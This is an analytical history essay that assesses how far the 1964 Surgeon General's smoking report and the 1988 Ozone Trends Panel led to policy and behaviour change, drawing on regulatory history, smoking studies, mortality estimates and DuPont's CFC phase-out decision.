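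LeMaistre and colleagues present the criteria as new, but CDC's *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014) notes that earlier reviews had used similar ones. It says the committee improved on those reviews by stating the criteria more explicitly and answering other explanations in detail. This is probably the fairer description. Burney had asked people to trust his conclusion, whereas a sceptical doctor or lawyer could check each step of the 1964 argument and point out any errors.

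The members also decided that they all had to agree on every conclusion, which led them into a mistake about nicotine. Most of them thought it was addictive. Maurice Seevers, a pharmacologist who had helped to write the World Health Organization's definitions, insisted that smoking was only a "habituation" under those definitions, and the committee gave in. The organisation dropped the distinction between habituation and addiction later the same year. The authors have no obvious reason to invent an error by their own committee, so this part of the book deserves more trust than its accounts of courage.

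### Release

The staff had parts of the report printed at different shops at night so that no printer would see the whole text. At the November meeting the members decided that the summary chapter was not forceful enough. Bayne-Jones revised it with Hundley and the staff, and the committee approved the result just before Christmas. The Public Health Service therefore helped draft the most widely read pages, which partly conflicts with the book's claim of complete independence, although the members approved every word. The members spent about twenty minutes looking for an ending to their overall judgment. LeMaistre says that he suggested "warrant appropriate remedial action" and that the others were too tired to keep looking.

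On Saturday 11 January 1964, with the stock market closed, Terry's staff gave reporters one copy each of the report in a State Department auditorium. The reporters had ninety minutes to read it before they could ask questions, and could not leave until the press conference was over. One asked whether the report was now the official view of the Public Health Service. Terry said it was not, because his staff had yet to review it. He officially accepted it on 27 January. He had already begun sending copies to doctors across the country, with a letter dated 15 January that appears in the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *The Landmark 1964 Surgeon General’s Report on Smoking and Health*.

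According to AJMC, the columnist Drew Pearson had reported in October that the committee would link smoking with cancer, so the main conclusion was not much of a secret. The release made the finding common knowledge in a single weekend, under the government's name. This fits the argument that publication itself can prompt action, but does not prove it, because the report contained much more evidence than a newspaper column.

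The report probably sped up a change in medical opinion that was already well advanced. LeMaistre and colleagues claim that it ended serious medical debate, but in a poll published in 1960, 33% of doctors said smoking was definitely a cause of lung cancer and 31% said it probably was. In a federal survey in 1965, more than 90% associated smoking with the disease. Some of the increase may reflect the different questions, since a doctor can see an association without accepting a cause, and some may reflect new studies published in the meantime.

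### The second phase

At the press conference Terry could not say what the remedies would be or when anyone would propose them. The second phase never took place. LeMaistre and colleagues blame the change of president after Kennedy's assassination in November 1963. Lyndon Johnson needed votes from the tobacco states for civil rights, his social programmes and the war in Vietnam. Philip Morris had also hired Abe Fortas, Johnson's friend and personal lawyer, as a lobbyist.

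This is a plausible motive, but Kennedy had much the same one. The book records that his staff did not want to lose the support of the tobacco states, and it had taken a year and a reporter's question to get even the first phase started. A second phase might well have been dropped under Kennedy too. Terry had made it easier for ten scientists to agree by separating the hazard from the remedy, but as a result their report contained no instructions for anyone. Any action now depended on bodies that already had their own legal powers.

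### The FTC's warning rule

The FTC was the first to act. It had brought cases against the major cigarette companies in the 1940s over health claims in their advertising, but according to CDC, its power over such claims was limited. Its request for guidance in 1962 shows that it wanted a medical finding to rely on. Other officials were also waiting. In April 1963 the head of the Food and Drug Administration drafted a letter to Neuberger saying he would like the committee's comments before recommending whether the law should cover tobacco. The review may therefore have delayed some decisions before it made others possible.

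A week after the release, the FTC announced that it would write rules on cigarette labelling and advertising. In June 1964 it issued a rule requiring a health warning, which AJMC reports was based on the committee's findings. Neuberger had sent the FTC chairman a proposed warning for cigarette packets five days before the release. Her former aide Michael Pertschuk recalled in 2006 that Johnson had telephoned the chairman, who "got cold feet" over the weekend of the release but went ahead. Pertschuk heard this from one of the commissioners, so his account is second-hand, and he gave it more than 40 years after the events.

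The case that the report caused government action is strongest for the FTC. The agency had asked for a finding beforehand, used it afterwards, and acted within six months. It had done nothing comparable after Burney's statement in 1959. Without the report, the FTC might still have acted eventually, but it would have had much less to rely on when the industry challenged it.

### The 1965 labelling act

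The FTC's rule never took effect, because Congress replaced it with the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965. The table compares the warnings.

| Source | What the warning said | Where it had to appear |
|---|---|---|
| FTC rule, June 1964 | Smoking is dangerous to health and may cause death from cancer and other diseases | Packets and advertisements |
| Act of 1965 | "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health" | Packets only |
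| Act of 1969 | "The Surgeon General Has Determined that Cigarette Smoking Is Dangerous to Your Health" | Packets only |

The committee had written that smoking "is a health hazard". Congress changed this to "may be hazardous" and removed the references to cancer and death from the warning. It also prohibited any other health warning on packets, so no state could require a stronger one.

Industry papers suggest that this was close to what the companies wanted. Eighteen days after the release, George Weissman, the president of Philip Morris, wrote to his chairman that the industry should seek "a mild federal labeling" law to "thwart the efforts of various states". LeMaistre and colleagues, who quote the memo, say that tobacco interests "bullied" Congress into the weaker version. The memo shows what one company intended, but not why members of Congress voted as they did. The companies also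 had help from the American Medical Association, which opposed early efforts to regulate cigarette advertising shortly after accepting $10 million from them for research.

The report therefore contributed to the 1965 act by creating a demand for warnings that Congress could not easily ignore, and by giving the companies a reason to prefer one mild national law to an FTC rule and a variety of state laws. Without the report, there would probably have been no federal warning in 1965, although the act's warning was weaker than the one the FTC had ordered.

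One part of the act worked against the industry in the longer run. According to AJMC, it required the health department to report to Congress annually on the effects of smoking, and the FTC to report annually on how well the warning was working. The single review was thus followed by a series of reports, and Congress received the evidence every year without having to request it.

### Broadcast advertising, 1967 to 1971

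The next step came from the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses radio and television stations and had played no part in the committee's work. Under its fairness doctrine, a station that broadcast one side of a controversial public issue had to give time to the other side. In 1967, after a complaint from a young lawyer named John Banzhaf, the commission applied the doctrine to cigarette advertisements. It cited the 1964 report and the 1965 act as evidence that smoking was such an issue, so Congress's mild warning ended up helping the industry's opponents.

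Stations that carried cigarette advertisements now also had to broadcast messages against smoking, at no charge to the health groups. *Changes in the Smoking-and-Health Environment*, a chapter of the Surgeon General's 1989 report, dates these messages to 1967 to 1970 and lists them among the main events of the campaign against smoking. The committee had never discussed requiring such messages, but three years later a regulator could cite its official finding to justify them.

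Congress then passed the Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969, which banned cigarette advertising on radio and television. The new packet warning cited the Surgeon General as its authority and used the word "dangerous", which the FTC had tried to require five years earlier. The Surgeon General had issued further reports by then, so the 1964 committee deserves only part of the credit. In return, Congress gave the industry a provision that, according to AJMC, stopped states and cities from regulating other cigarette advertising, such as billboards.

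The National Library of Medicine dates the broadcast ban to September 1970, but the advertisements continued until the start of January 1971. Once the advertisements ended, the fairness doctrine no longer required stations to carry anti-smoking messages, and health groups lost most of their free airtime.

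## Smoking data before and after the reports of 1962 and 1964

Smokers who believed the 1964 report could stop buying cigarettes the next day, without waiting for Congress to act. Sales figures and surveys from before and after the report's release give some idea of how many did.

### Cigarettes per adult

The usual measure of smoking is the number of cigarettes sold in a year divided by the number of adults. It draws on production and tax records, which are more reliable than what smokers say about themselves. According to *Changes in the Smoking-and-Health Environment*, most studies found that this figure fell by 3 to 8% in years of major news about smoking and health, such as 1964.

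Total sales soon recovered, and American Heritage reports new records in 1965 and 1966. Consumption per adult rose less than total sales because the population was growing, and economists disagree about whether it fully recovered. Many concluded that it quickly returned to its old level after each burst of news, while others thought that some of this news had lowered demand permanently. A 2002 study of sales found no decline associated with the 1964 report.

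The effect of the reports depends on how much people would have smoked without them. Women's smoking had climbed rapidly since the Second World War, as men's had two or three decades earlier. The health economist Kenneth Warner argued that it would have kept climbing, so even a level rate after 1964 was a sign of success. He estimated that by 1987 Americans would have smoked 79% more per adult without the campaign against smoking, or 89% more if changes in price are also attributed to the campaign. Such estimates become less reliable the further they extend past 1964, because they depend on the assumption that nothing else would have turned people against cigarettes.

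Smoking had begun to decline among some men before the reports. Among men born in the 1920s, the share who smoked peaked at 70% in 1953, when news of a link with cancer first reached a wide public. Among those born in the 1930s, it peaked at 61% in 1962. Many smokers also responded to the news of the 1950s by switching to filtered brands, whose market share rose from 1% in 1952 to 38% in 1957. By 1989, nobody had established whether filters benefited smokers overall.

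### Pregnant women, 1959 to 1966

A flat national smoking total can hide large changes in both directions, because people who quit are offset by people who start. *Education, Knowledge and the Evolution of Disparities in Health* (Aizer and Stroud, 2010) found such changes in the records of a medical study of pregnant women. The study recruited 59,391 women, nearly half of them smokers, through public clinics at twelve urban medical centres between 1959 and 1966. It recorded their smoking during the pregnancy, so the data do not depend on what the women remembered years later.

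Everyone in the country could hear about the 1964 report, so there was no unexposed group for comparison. Aizer and Stroud therefore compared women with more and less schooling. Before the report, high school graduates were about 5 percentage points less likely to smoke than women who had not finished high school. By 1966 the gap was close to 10 points. Graduates were smoking less and the other women more, and these changes cancelled out.

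The table gives the difference associated with each additional year of schooling, allowing for other characteristics of the mothers.

| Outcome | 1962–63 | 1964–65 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of smoking | 1.6 points lower | 2.3 points lower |
| Cigarettes per day | 0.36 fewer | 0.49 fewer |
| Probability of smoking at least a pack a day | 0.5 points lower | 0.5 points lower |
| Cotinine in the blood (nanograms per millilitre) | 5.9 lower | 10.9 lower |
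| Baby's birth weight | 11 grams higher | 14 grams higher |

A woman with four more years of schooling than another was thus about 6 percentage points less likely to smoke before the report and about 9 afterward. Heavy smoking did not follow this pattern, and the change in birth weight is too small to distinguish from chance.

Educated women might have become more reluctant to admit that they smoked. Blood tests for cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine, do not depend on what anyone says, and they support the survey answers but not conclusively. The gap in cotinine widened too, but Aizer and Stroud had measurements for only 346 women before the report and 293 after it. Based on their standard errors, a change that large would arise by chance about one time in eight. They give the increase as 40% in the text, but the figures in their table imply about 85%.

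Two further checks weaken the result. When Aizer and Stroud allowed for the possibility that the gap was already changing before 1964, the additional drop in the probability of smoking was only just statistically significant, and the drop in cigarettes per day was not significant. They also followed women who had more than one baby during the study, so that changes in which women came to the clinics could not affect the results. Relative to the general trend, the probability of smoking fell by similar amounts in both groups, 3.8 percentage points among the graduates and 3.1 among the women without a diploma. Graduates cut their daily cigarettes by twice as much, but these estimates are imprecise. Aizer and Stroud's conclusion that the less educated did not respond is therefore too strong. Some of the widening of the gap may have come from less educated women who joined the study later and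 smoked more.

The women in the study were also poorer and less educated than Americans in general, and there had been warnings about smoking before 1964. Economists who asked people in later decades to recall their smoking histories found no sudden change in 1964, though memory may blur a change over a year or two. The clinic records can show at most that the report widened the gap between two groups. They cannot show how much it reduced smoking overall, because every woman in them lived in a country where the report was front-page news.

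### Britain after March 1962

The Royal College of Physicians' *Smoking and health* appeared on 7 March 1962, nearly two years before the American report. It based its case against cigarettes largely on research by Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill, who had compared the health of smokers and non-smokers. Unlike Surgeon General Terry's committee, the College also recommended government action, and it asked doctors to help their patients stop smoking. The College launched the report with its first press conference. Berridge, in *Medicine and the Public*, treats this as a change in the medical profession, with doctors claiming the right to address the public and the government.

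The first 10,000 copies of the 1962 report sold out in two days, according to the Royal College of Physicians' *Smoke signals*, and Americans bought 30,000 within weeks. Some of the American women in the "before" group may therefore have already heard the report's warning about smoking.

The British government responded at first by publicizing the report's findings. Five days after publication, the health minister, Enoch Powell, told Parliament that he was asking local health authorities to spread the report's conclusions through their health education, as Hansard's *Lung Cancer (Cigarette Smoking)* records. A change in smoking soon afterward is therefore easier to attribute to information than to regulation. Cigarette sales began to fall, according to the Royal College of Physicians' *The respiratory health of the nation*, and many smokers switched to filtered brands. But several of the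 British studies that the 1989 American chapter reviews concluded that consumption soon returned to its earlier level.

*Smoking, information, and education* (James, 2024) used data on the British public's smoking habits from 1958 to 1965. Like the American study, it compared people with more and less schooling before and after the report. Smoking fell among those with more schooling. To test whether they had simply been more likely to hear the news, James checked whether people who owned a television or read newspapers responded more strongly than people who did not, and found no such difference. An earlier version of the study documented a surge in media coverage of smoking and lung cancer after the report, so a television or a newspaper would have been a good way to hear of it.

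James concludes that educated people made more use of the information, rather than receiving more of it. This is plausible, but owning a television is a crude measure of access. By 1962 someone without one could easily hear about the report from a neighbour or a doctor. Education is also correlated with income, occupation and friends' habits, any of which could make it easier to quit smoking. Aizer and Stroud found no break around 1964 when they compared richer and poorer American women, or women with higher and lower scores on an intelligence test.

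The two studies strengthen each other because the reports came out in different countries and different years. A coincidence in one country, such as a local change in who attended clinics, could not explain both results. Both studies still assume that, without a report, the gap between the more and less educated would have continued as before.

### Information as a remedy

James found that a gap in knowledge of the risks remained twenty years after the College's report, despite repetition of the message. This suggests that access to the information was not the main obstacle. Even equal knowledge might not have led to equal behavior. Aizer and Stroud cite two American studies in which differences in knowledge explained little of the educational gap in smoking, and educated people changed their behavior more in response to the same knowledge.

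Friends and neighbours may partly explain why smoking fell more among people with more schooling. In cities where people with and without high school diplomas lived apart, four more years of schooling was associated with an additional drop of nearly 4 percentage points in the probability of smoking after the report. Where they lived closer together, the additional drop was less than 1 point. A woman whose friends are quitting hears more about the risks and is around less smoking. The calculation used earlier for governments also applies to her, since a smoker can believe the whole report and still continue if quitting is too hard.

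Doctors knew the risks of smoking and had colleagues who were quitting. Smoking among American doctors fell from around 40% in the 1960s to less than 10% by the 1980s, according to *The historical decline of tobacco smoking among United States physicians*. One survey had already reported a substantial decline in 1962, so the 1964 report cannot have started the decline.

A successful report can therefore widen a health gap, at least for a time. Among pregnant Americans, each additional year of schooling was associated with 0.21 fewer cigarettes a day in 1969, 0.48 fewer in 1980 and 0.14 fewer in 2006. Aizer and Stroud interpret this as knowledge gradually reaching everyone. In James's British data, however, the gap remained in 1980, although later reports had not widened it.

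More recent American figures also suggest that such gaps do not close by themselves. Tang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Smoking, education level and excess premature deaths in the USA*, report that between 1990 and 2024 the gap in current smoking between the most and least educated grew from 27 to 30 percentage points among men and from 21 to 37 among women. They also estimate that there would have been 3.2 million fewer premature deaths among white Americans with twelve years of schooling or less between 1992 and 2019 if death rates in their groups had fallen as fast as those of the most educated. They attribute 63% of these deaths to smoking. Part of the divergence reflects a change in the least educated group, which shrank by about 70% and probably became more disadvantaged. Aizer and Stroud's figures show the gap narrowing, but they cover only pregnant women, who have a special reason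 to stop smoking, so the same may not be true of other adults.

Governments should still publish reports, since withholding them would narrow the gap only by leaving educated people to smoke. But the gap suggests that governments should not rely on reports alone, because a tax or a smoke-free workplace also affects people who have not read them.

### The estimate of eight million deaths averted

*Tobacco control and the reduction in smoking-related premature deaths* (Holford, Meza, Warner and colleagues, 2014) estimates that tobacco control prevented 8 million premature deaths in the United States from 1964 to 2012. This is the figure people most often attach to the 1964 report. 2 Minute Medicine gives the range as 7.4 to 8.3 million, with 5.3 million deaths prevented among men and 2.7 million among women. Smoking still killed 17.6 million Americans in the same period, according to Medical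 Xpress (2014), so on this estimate tobacco control prevented just under a third of the deaths that smoking would otherwise have caused.

Nobody can count deaths that did not happen, so Holford and colleagues modelled them. They reconstructed the smoking history of each birth cohort, meaning the people born in a given period, from the rates at which its members started and stopped. They then constructed a second history for each cohort, showing how its members would probably have smoked without tobacco control. Applying the death rates of smokers, former smokers and people who never smoked to both histories gives two totals, and the difference between them is the number of deaths averted. In a simplified form that treats former smokers as non-smokers, the calculation for one cohort in one year is

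deaths averted = *N* × (*s*₀ − *s*₁) × (*m*ₛ − *m*ₙ)

where *N* is the size of the cohort, *s*₀ the share who would have smoked without tobacco control, *s*₁ the share who did smoke, and *m*ₛ and *m*ₙ the yearly death rates of smokers and non-smokers.

Warner's earlier estimates provide realistic values for the two shares. Of men born between 1921 and 1930, 32% smoked in 1985, and Warner thought that 53% would have done so without the campaign. That is a difference of 21,000 smokers among 100,000 such men. If 3% of smokers and 1.5% of other men die in a year, the campaign averted 315 deaths in this group that year. But if smoking would have fallen to 43% anyway, because of the news of the 1950s or a change in fashion, the campaign averted only 165. The result depends heavily on *s*₀, the only one of these quantities that nobody can observe.

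If the imagined history is wrong, the range of 7.4 to 8.3 million therefore understates the real uncertainty. Another model, in *Estimating Benefits of Past, Current, and Future Reductions in Smoking Rates* (van Meijgaard and Fielding, 2012), keeps the rates of starting and stopping smoking at their 1950s levels. In that model, tobacco control accounts for about 9% of the increase in men's life expectancy since 1960 and 14% of women's. The estimate of 8 million could also be too low, because Holford and colleagues used smokers' death risks from 1999, which have since turned out to be underestimates, according to 2 Minute Medicine.

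The larger problem for judging the report is that the imagined history leaves out everything done against smoking after 1964. This includes the packet warnings, the broadcast advertising ban, cigarette taxes, smoke-free laws, lawsuits and programmes to help people stop. The *50th Anniversary of the First Surgeon General's Report on Smoking and Health* (2014), a notice from CDC, credits the nearly 8 million averted deaths to "tobacco control efforts". David Levy, a co-author of the study, told Medical Xpress that the fall in smoking was due to the 1964 report "and the tobacco control activity that followed". Crediting the report with all 8 million means assuming that none of the later measures would have happened without it.

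It is more reasonable to assume that the same campaign would have started a few years later, since health charities, the FTC and Senator Neuberger were all pressing for action by 1962. Earlier estimates show roughly how much a delay would have mattered. An early study put the deaths averted between 1964 and 1978 at just over 200,000, according to Tobacco in Australia's *Quantifying the role of tobacco control in averting disease and early death*. Warner's update put the total by 1985 at 789,000, including 112,000 in 1985 alone. If the campaign had begun seven years later and saved lives at the same pace, it would have averted only about 200,000 deaths by 1985, so almost 590,000 would be attributable to the report. If it had begun one year later, the report's share would be about 112,000.

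## Company letters and treaty papers: the 1988 Ozone Trends Panel

On 4 March 1988, the chairman of DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, refused to stop making the chemicals. The Ozone Trends Panel published its findings on 15 March, and on 24 March he announced that DuPont would stop. These dates make the panel's influence on the company unusually easy to test. Smokers, by comparison, rarely leave a dated record of why they quit. The panel's influence on governments is harder to establish because they had already signed the main treaty.

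### The treaty came first

Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, six months before the panel reported. The treaty was to freeze CFC consumption at the 1986 level in July 1989, then cut it by 20% by mid-1993 and by a further 30% by mid-1998 (Zurer, 1988, *Studies on Ozone Destruction Expand Beyond Antarctic*). The US Senate's unanimous vote for the treaty also came shortly before the panel's announcement, according to the timeline *Additional Dates of Interest*.

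The panel had started work in October 1986, so early results could have reached the negotiators, but the negotiators did not take the first signs of a global ozone loss into account. Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalled in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that the argument for controls rested on computer forecasts. He said that thirty years of measurements had shown no significant loss over the middle latitudes, where most people in rich countries live.

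By then British scientists had reported the ozone hole, a collapse in ozone over Antarctica each spring, but nobody had established its cause. In a 1995 interview, published as *Interview with Robert Watson* (Grundmann, 2015), the NASA scientist who chaired the panel said the hole was officially irrelevant to the American position. He said he had advised officials to choose a policy they could defend even if the hole turned out to be natural. He believed the hole mattered more to the Europeans, some of whom had seen his satellite images.

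If any assessment helped bring about the Montreal Protocol, it was the earlier *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, which about 150 scientists worked on. Watson had pressed for a single international review after at least six or seven separate ones appeared within about two years. He said industry had focused on the differences between them.

### How the panel measured the loss

In 1985 scientists also reported, from satellite data, that ozone was falling by about 1% a year across the globe. This was far faster than the models predicted, so either the models or the instruments had to be wrong. More than 100 scientists from 12 countries took part in the panel's attempt to find out, according to NASA's *Present state of knowledge of the upper atmosphere 1988* (1988). They reanalysed nearly all the satellite and ground-based data on ozone, rather than only reviewing published studies.

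The satellite instruments relied on a plate that diffused sunlight. Years of sun exposure had degraded the plate, and nobody could determine exactly how fast. The panel therefore turned to the ground stations. Most of them used a Dobson spectrophotometer, which compares sunlight at two ultraviolet wavelengths, one that ozone absorbs fairly strongly and one that it absorbs only slightly. The weaker the first is relative to the second, the more ozone lies overhead.

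The station records had faults too. Staff had sometimes recalibrated an instrument without recording it, which could look like a change in the ozone layer. *Trends in Total Column Ozone Measurements*, the panel's chapter on these data, describes how Rowland, Angell and colleagues looked for the jumps this caused. They compared each station with its neighbours, with temperatures high in the atmosphere and with satellite readings taken overhead. They then corrected the monthly averages using the stations' own records, and used the whole network to correct the satellite. The circularity in checking the stations and the satellite against each other was limited, because a recalibration produces a sudden jump at one station, while the satellite drifted slowly relative to all of them.

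The panel concluded that the reported satellite trends were "erroneously large". After correction, the satellite data showed that ozone fell by 2 to 3% between October 1978 and October 1985, not by the 7% or so that the earlier claim implied. The sun had also moved from the most active to the least active part of its eleven-year cycle, which by itself should have lowered ozone by 0.7 to 2%. *Global average ozone change from November 1978 to May 1990* later supported the correction. It reported a global loss of 3.5% over eleven years, based on recalibrated satellite data that agreed with measurements from 39 ground stations.

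For the long-term trend, Rowland and colleagues used the ground stations alone. In simplified form, their statistical model was

ozone = *A*ₘ + *bS* + *cQ* + *k*ₘ*T* + error

where *A*ₘ is the normal level for calendar month *m*, *S* measures solar activity, and *Q* measures a natural reversal of the winds over the equator roughly every 28 months. *T* is zero up to 1969 and rises by one each year after that. The yearly trend that remains after allowing for the sun and the winds is *k*ₘ.

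Fitting a separate trend for each month greatly increased the estimated ozone loss. The standard method fitted one trend for the whole year and gave a loss of 0.14 Dobson units a year between 53 and 64°N. When Rowland and colleagues fitted monthly trends and averaged the twelve, they got 0.52. Ozone at those latitudes averages about 360 units, so the estimated loss over 17 years rose from 0.7% to 2.5%. Because ozone varies most in winter, the single trend gave little weight to the winter months, when most of the loss had occurred.

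| Latitude | Winter loss, 1970–86 | Summer loss, 1970–86 |
|---|---|---|
| 53–64°N | 6.2% (± 1.5) | 0.2% (± 0.8) |
| 40–52°N | 4.7% (± 1.5) | 1.9% (± 0.7) |
| 30–39°N | 2.3% (± 1.3) | 1.9% (± 0.8) |

Across 30 to 64°N, the panel reported year-round ozone losses of 1.7 to 3.0% between 1969 and 1986, and winter losses of 2.3 to 6.2%. Rowland and colleagues also checked whether a volcanic eruption and a strong El Niño in 1982–83 could have caused the decline. They repeated the analysis with the data ending in 1980, then in 1981, and so on, and found that the winter decline was already visible before either event.

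At a workshop in Colorado in May 1988, a Canadian government scientist, Wayne Evans, called these corrections to the station data "politically unacceptable and scientifically unacceptable". Zurer reported that most of the atmospheric scientists there accepted them. Five later reanalyses of the same data put the average winter loss at 3.2 to 4.0%, against the panel's 4.4%, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Scientific Assessment of Stratospheric Ozone* (1989). The panel's figure may have been a little high, but its main result did not depend on one choice of method.

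### A critic and a producer on the same panel

F. Sherwood Rowland, who chaired that chapter, was the best-known critic of CFCs. He and Mario Molina had proposed in 1974 that the chemicals destroy ozone, and he had called for a ban ever since. The Los Angeles Times' *Ozone Warning* describes how the industry disparaged him and how invitations to speak dried up. According to Watson, Rowland helped ensure that the panel examined the losses by season and latitude rather than as a global annual average.

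Mack McFarland, an atmospheric scientist at DuPont, worked on the same chapter and was the panel's only member from industry. Watson sought legitimacy by including people from both sides, unlike Surgeon General Terry, who had sought it by excluding everyone who had taken a public position on smoking. Watson also kept the sponsoring agencies from reviewing or censoring the text. He generally avoided public statements on regulation, although he once told a senator that he favoured a freeze and a cut of about 20%.

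DuPont evidently trusted Watson. Before an American television discussion of ozone planned for 24 March, DuPont's public affairs manager objected that the guests included two critics of CFCs. He suggested replacing one with Watson, whom he called a "true, objective scientist". DuPont therefore could not easily dismiss the findings of the panel Watson chaired as biased.

### The letters

DuPont had resisted controls for most of the previous fourteen years. In a newspaper advertisement in June 1975, it promised to stop production if "reputable evidence" showed that CFCs endangered health by depleting ozone. But it warned of heavy economic costs, and in 1980 it helped organise an industry alliance against further rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer* reported that three senators cited the 1975 promise in 1988.

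| Date in 1988 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 February | Senators Stafford, Baucus and Durenberger ask DuPont to honour its promise |
| 4 March | Richard Heckert, the chairman, repeats the promise but says the evidence does not call for "dramatic CFC emission reductions" |
| 15 March | The panel publishes its findings |
| 24 March | Heckert announces an "orderly transition to the total phase-out" of the chemicals |

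Heckert's second letter cited the panel's findings as "important new information". DuPont had a motive to credit science rather than political pressure or its own profits, so his explanation alone is weak evidence. The dates are stronger evidence, because factors that had already been present for years on 4 March cannot explain why he reversed himself by 24 March.

Pressure from the senators is the most plausible rival explanation for DuPont's decision. Baucus had scheduled hearings for the following week, and many people regarded the senators' letter as an embarrassment for the company. *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that company officials denied the letter had affected the decision. It also reported that when they visited senators to explain the new policy, they left out Stafford, who had instigated the letter. Before the panel reported, however,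 the letter had produced only a refusal. It probably mattered because it led Heckert to repeat the promise in writing eleven days before the panel presented its evidence.

McFarland worked for DuPont and had contributed to the panel's findings, yet he and Joseph Steed, the environmental manager of DuPont's CFC division, recommended ending production only when the study became public. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, do not record whether McFarland had told his managers what was coming. If he had, knowing the findings was not enough to make the company act until they were published. Maxwell and Briscoe give two reasons why publication might have mattered. DuPont's officials expected the findings to bring tighter regulation, and its vice-president for external affairs argued that rivals would withdraw first if DuPont waited. This fits the earlier argument that a public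 report changes what each party expects of the others, but a duty of confidentiality could have caused the same delay.

Other producers received the same report and reacted differently. An Allied-Signal scientist who chaired a research group of 19 CFC producers said in May that "industry silence doesn't mean we agree", and the group was reanalysing the raw data. Since the findings did not make every producer act at once, something about DuPont must explain why it moved in nine days.

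### Low profits and new markets

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont had largely made its decision in 1986, for commercial reasons. The United States had banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays in 1978, which left American producers with too many factories. Inflation-adjusted CFC prices stayed flat for more than a decade. DuPont's chemists had identified replacements by the late 1970s, but these were too toxic or too expensive to compete with CFCs. DuPont stopped funding the research in the early 1980s, when political pressure eased and new scientific reports predicted smaller ozone losses.

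Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont expected replacements to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs. Few companies could make them, so profit margins would be higher too. But customers would not pay that much while CFCs remained available. DuPont therefore needed governments to restrict CFCs before it could sell the replacements. It needed those restrictions everywhere, since European firms had gained market share after the American aerosol ban.

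The threat of purely American rules also pushed DuPont towards an international agreement, which was a safer prospect for the company than strict rules at home. EPA officials said in 1986 that only an immediate 85% cut in production would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. Papers in the Reagan Library (2024) show other officials objecting that unilateral action in 1987 could seriously harm American industry, and asking whether the EPA would relax its rules if the treaty turned out to be weaker.

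Science also contributed in 1986. Using models and assumptions similar to those in an international assessment from the year before, Steed and McFarland forecast that continued growth in CFCs would cause significant ozone loss. That September, DuPont announced support for a worldwide limit on emissions. It still saw "no immediate hazard" at current levels, but said that replacements could be on the market in about five years if companies had the right incentives.

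This account explains why DuPont supported a treaty and why it could afford a phase-out, but it does not explain the letters. Maxwell and Briscoe write that the decision of March 1988 "merely accelerated" a process under way since 1986, but in 1986 DuPont had asked for a limit, not an end to production. It preferred a transition of twenty to thirty years, and on 4 March its chairman was still rejecting deep cuts. One DuPont manager later told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect of the decision during the week they made it. This may well be true, because the company had worked out the commercial case two years earlier.

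Replacements had lowered DuPont's cost of acting, and the panel's findings then took the company past the threshold for action in the earlier calculation. DuPont would probably still have given up CFCs without the panel, but later and with less certainty about the date. If there had been no replacements, it might have responded to the findings by asking for more research, as it had in the 1970s.

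### Did the panel agree on the cause?

The panel agreed that ozone had declined over both the northern hemisphere and Antarctica, but it was much more confident about the cause in Antarctica. It wrote that the northern losses "may be due wholly, or in part" to the build-up of trace gases, mainly CFCs. For the Antarctic hole, it concluded that the "weight of evidence strongly indicates" that man-made chlorine was primarily responsible.

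The difference reflected the stronger evidence from Antarctica. In September 1987 a NASA research plane had flown into the ozone hole and found about 500 times the normal level of chlorine monoxide, a molecule that forms when chlorine destroys ozone. Ozone fell sharply where chlorine monoxide rose. No such measurements existed for the northern middle latitudes, where winter losses were two to three times as large as the models predicted. The panel had ruled out the known natural cycles, but the mismatch suggested that the models left something out. The 1989 assessment was slightly more cautious than the panel, saying that CFCs might account for the northern losses "in part".

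Benedick therefore goes too far when he says, as a general claim, that the panel implicated CFCs beyond dispute. The campaign document *Du Pont* reproduces a longer extract from Heckert's letter of 4 March, in which he objected that there was "no available measure of the contribution of CFCs to any observed ozone change". The panel did not supply that measure for the northern hemisphere, but DuPont reversed its position anyway. An observed loss over populated countries and a proven mechanism over Antarctica were enough. On the linear model, the company should have waited until scientists had also settled the cause in the north.

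### From the 1989 review to London

The Montreal Protocol required its members to review the controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that. At least a year before each review, they had to convene expert panels on the science, the environmental effects, the technology and the economics. Governments therefore had a scheduled decision to make after an ozone assessment, but had none scheduled after the 1964 committee's report on smoking.

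Officials used the panel's findings in 1988, before the first review. In May a UN Environment Programme official told Zurer that the new data on Antarctica and on global trends had led the agency to bring the scientific reassessment forward from 1990 to mid-1989. In September Lee Thomas, the head of the EPA, cited the panel when he called for a complete phase-out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). The newspaper called this a major policy change, but Maxwell and Briscoe note that before Montreal the EPA had pushed for a phase-out within a decade. The findings may mainly have led Thomas to revive that earlier aim.

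Watson co-chaired the new scientific panel, and both Rowland and McFarland contributed to its report or reviewed it. Haas's theory of expert networks would predict such continuity. UNEP's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989) combined the findings of the four panels for governments. It listed the northern decline as one of four major scientific findings since Montreal, alongside the cause of the Antarctic hole, signs of similar chemistry in the Arctic and the shortcomings of the models.

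The synthesis also showed why the 1987 treaty was too weak. CFCs remain in the atmosphere for decades or longer. If it took an 85% cut to stop the build-up, natural processes were removing about 15 units for every 100 that factories released. After the treaty's 50% cut, factories would still release 50 units a year, and the atmosphere would gain 35. The table gives UNEP's projected chlorine levels for 2050, compared with about 3 parts per billion in 1989.

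| Policy | Chlorine in 2050 (parts per billion) | Antarctic ozone hole |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol as signed | About 8 | As bad or worse |
| End CFCs | About 6 | As bad or worse |
| End CFCs and freeze methyl chloroform, a solvent | About 4.5 | Similar |
| End CFCs, methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride | About 3.5 | Unchanged |
| The same, with fewer and less harmful substitutes | Slightly below 3 | Unchanged, with recovery after 2100 |

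The technology panel judged that countries could cut use of the main CFCs by 95 to 98% by 2000. The economics panel expected the first half of the reduction to cost little or nothing overall. Within a few months, governments had learned that the danger was greater and the remedy cheaper than they had assumed in Montreal.

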